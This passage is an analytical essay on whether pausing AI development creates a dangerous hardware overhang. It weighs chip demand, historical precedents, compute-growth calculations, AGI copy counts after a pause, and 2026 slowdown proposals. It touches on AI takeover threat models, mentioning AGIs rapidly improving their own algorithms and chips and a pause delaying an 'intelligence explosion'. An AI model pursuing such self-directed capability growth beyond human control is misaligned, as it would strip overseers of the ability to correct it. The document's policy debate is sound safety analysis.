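
In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger doubts that slowing AI development would build up unused hardware. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs, so a ban on AI progress should reduce investment in both. A reader of the post objected that computing will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI.

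Whether a slowdown leaves hardware unused depends on what it covers. If developers stop training more capable models but go on selling the ones they have, they still need chips, and in autumn 2026 they had too few. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* gives an estimate that the cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. A company that stopped training could easily have found customers for the chips it freed. The investment firm Invesco, in *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (2026), saw better models and wider adoption as the two main sources of demand for computing. A real slowdown would threaten the demand that comes from better models, but Invesco expected the investment boom to survive.

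Chips that serve customers still count towards the hardware ratio, so a pause can build up a hardware overhang while every chip is busy.

Chip investment could also fall because of weak revenue and local opposition to data centres. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They report that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. They expect construction to slow and training to become more expensive, which would push developers towards serving customers.

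The overhang argument largely doesn't apply to a slowdown that reduces the supply of computing power. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) suggested that if AGI was likely to come late and suddenly, it might help to set up institutions beforehand, and perhaps even to slow Moore's law deliberately. He doubted anyone would do it, because most people wouldn't see the breakthrough coming, and he questioned who would want to slow Moore's law. Voters' opposition to data centres in 2026 showed that slowing the growth of hardware can be popular, although the voters had their own reasons and blocking a data centre doesn't stop chips from improving.

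### Whether developers would catch up

Heninger looked for other technologies that had caught up after a pause. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, and found one partial example. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when industry turned to war work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, though speeds never quite returned to the old trend. In a reply on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he said the US navy between the world wars might look somewhat similar, but he still considered overhang uncommon.

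This is fairly weak evidence about AI. History contains few real tests, because few technologies have depended so heavily on one input that was improving so fast, and governments rarely lift a ban completely. The AI boom is a partial counterexample. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They could switch to AI chips easily, and the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold from the beginning of 2022. The boom shows that an industry can put existing capacity to a new use within a few years, although no pause had caused this capacity to build up.

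Whether it could do so within months is less clear. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer that caught up fully after a two-year pause would start with a run 25 times larger than its last. If that last run was the size of Grok 4's, the new one would take about 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days with a twentieth of its chips. After growing 2.5-fold a year for two years, the fleet could do the larger run in the same time with only a fifth of its chips.

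Knowledge of how to use the hardware might not build up during a pause. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), points out that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. He asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. It would probably have been a good deal weaker, since nobody then knew the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data. Progress also brings in revenue, investors and talented staff, all of which a pause would reduce. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, adds that some development work has to happen in order, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

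Research on algorithms is harder to stop than large training runs, because it can be done with small ones. Stein-Perlman doubts that a cap on training would lead laboratories to do much more of this research, since they already have every reason to improve their algorithms. But even if they only did as much as before, they would come out of the pause with better software as well as more chips.

The size of the jump also depends on how the restriction ends. A government might repeal it suddenly because a rival country had pulled ahead, or a court might strike it down. The government could instead raise a ceiling on training compute gradually, which would prevent most of the jump. Heninger thinks temporary bans are more likely to last or to leave permanent rules behind. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed most of them under strict guidelines after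 a conference the next year.

### What a pause would gain and cost

Suppose a two-year pause begins just as a developer is about to finish an AGI, and its fleet could run 70,000 copies, the earlier estimate for long texts. The table applies the formula from the previous section to a company with 1,000 researchers and leaves out the feedback from better software.

| During the pause | AGIs on the first day | Pace of software progress | Time to make three years' progress |
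|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 70,000 | 3.6 times normal | 10 months |
| Fleet grows 1.3-fold a year | 118,000 | 4.2 times | 8.6 months |
| Fleet grows 2.5-fold a year | 440,000 | 6.2 times | 5.8 months |
| The same, and the running requirement halves every 13 months | 1.6 million | 9.1 times | 4 months |

The 13 months in the bottom row is the earlier estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient when runs stay small. Using it here requires assuming that running an AGI becomes more efficient at the same rate.

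In the worst of these cases, the pause gains 24 months before AGI and loses six afterwards. It would do harm overall only if a month after AGI were worth more than four times as much for safety as a month before it. That is possible. Stein-Perlman expects time to be most valuable near the end, when researchers can study more powerful models and see the dangers more clearly. But in this example, researchers already have something close to AGI to study when the pause comes. A pause many years earlier would give them less to work with.

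The calculation may understate the danger, because a developer could use its extra chips to train a smarter AGI instead of running more copies of the original one. Society would then skip some intermediate levels of AI capability. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* compares the time needed to use up an overhang with the length of a gradual takeoff. If the gradual takeoff would last two years, much is lost only if catching up takes a few months, or a year at most, and the essay says it would probably take longer.

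### Whether hurrying would make AGI safer

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call racing ahead "suicidal" because nobody is close to solving alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably care about what its designers want. Building more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve it, and they doubt that a rapid succession of ever smarter systems would help people learn how.

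They also doubt that an early AGI would bring a gradual takeoff. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might still be smart enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster AIs could follow soon after. But a single AGI at the level of a capable researcher would hardly change the pace of research (see the earlier figures for a ratio of 1), though a much smarter one might. Their other objection, that the chips used for training could then run many copies of the AI, is stronger because it applies no matter how early AGI arrives.

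Byrnes answers that hurrying can't prevent an overhang that already exists. If one gaming card can run an AGI, as he thinks likely, people all over the world own the necessary hardware. His argument doesn't depend on an estimate that low. Even if an AGI needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times his upper limit, OpenAI could have run about 11,000 AGIs at the end of 2025. Hurrying could still keep the overhang from growing, but a developer would face a sudden jump whether it had 70,000 AGIs or 440,000.

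Altman's argument applies better to an AGI that needs most of its developer's hardware to run. In that case, waiting could lead to thousands of AGIs instead of one slow one. But this is a reason to hurry only if such an AGI is likely and the extra years wouldn't produce much safety research.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests on its model Astra. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) calls this an expensive step that companies almost never take, because each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers and staff. Anthropic also paused some training that year.

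Pauses this short barely affect the hardware ratio, because a chip fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by only about 5% in three weeks. Research also continued. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. In a longer pause of the same kind, algorithms would keep improving while chips accumulated, much as in the bottom row of the table.

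In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the letter *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar appeal. Altman backed Amodei's call, though three years earlier he had presented an early AGI as part of the safest course. In the commentary that followed, neither supporters nor critics seem to have made much use of the overhang argument. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, noted that a joint slowdown could relieve the laboratories' finances, though there was no public proof that this was the motive. iDNES.cz's *Přibrzdit, nebo vydělat?* described investors' huge bets on chips and data centres as an obstacle to slowing down.

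The size of the American lead over China could affect how a pause ends. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Limiting the computing power of US laboratories would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, fear of China is less likely to force a sudden end to an American slowdown.

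The most concrete plan for a slowdown leaves the chips in place. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In its example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The paper estimates very roughly that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

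If fleets kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the developer with 70,000 AGIs would have 175,000 after that delay, and would make three years of software progress in 7.6 months instead of 10. The plan would gain a year but lose about ten weeks of it to this faster progress. However, if a company in Larsen and Dean's example dropped the limit, it could more than triple its computing for capabilities research almost at once, without buying more chips. Larsen and Dean think one year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.
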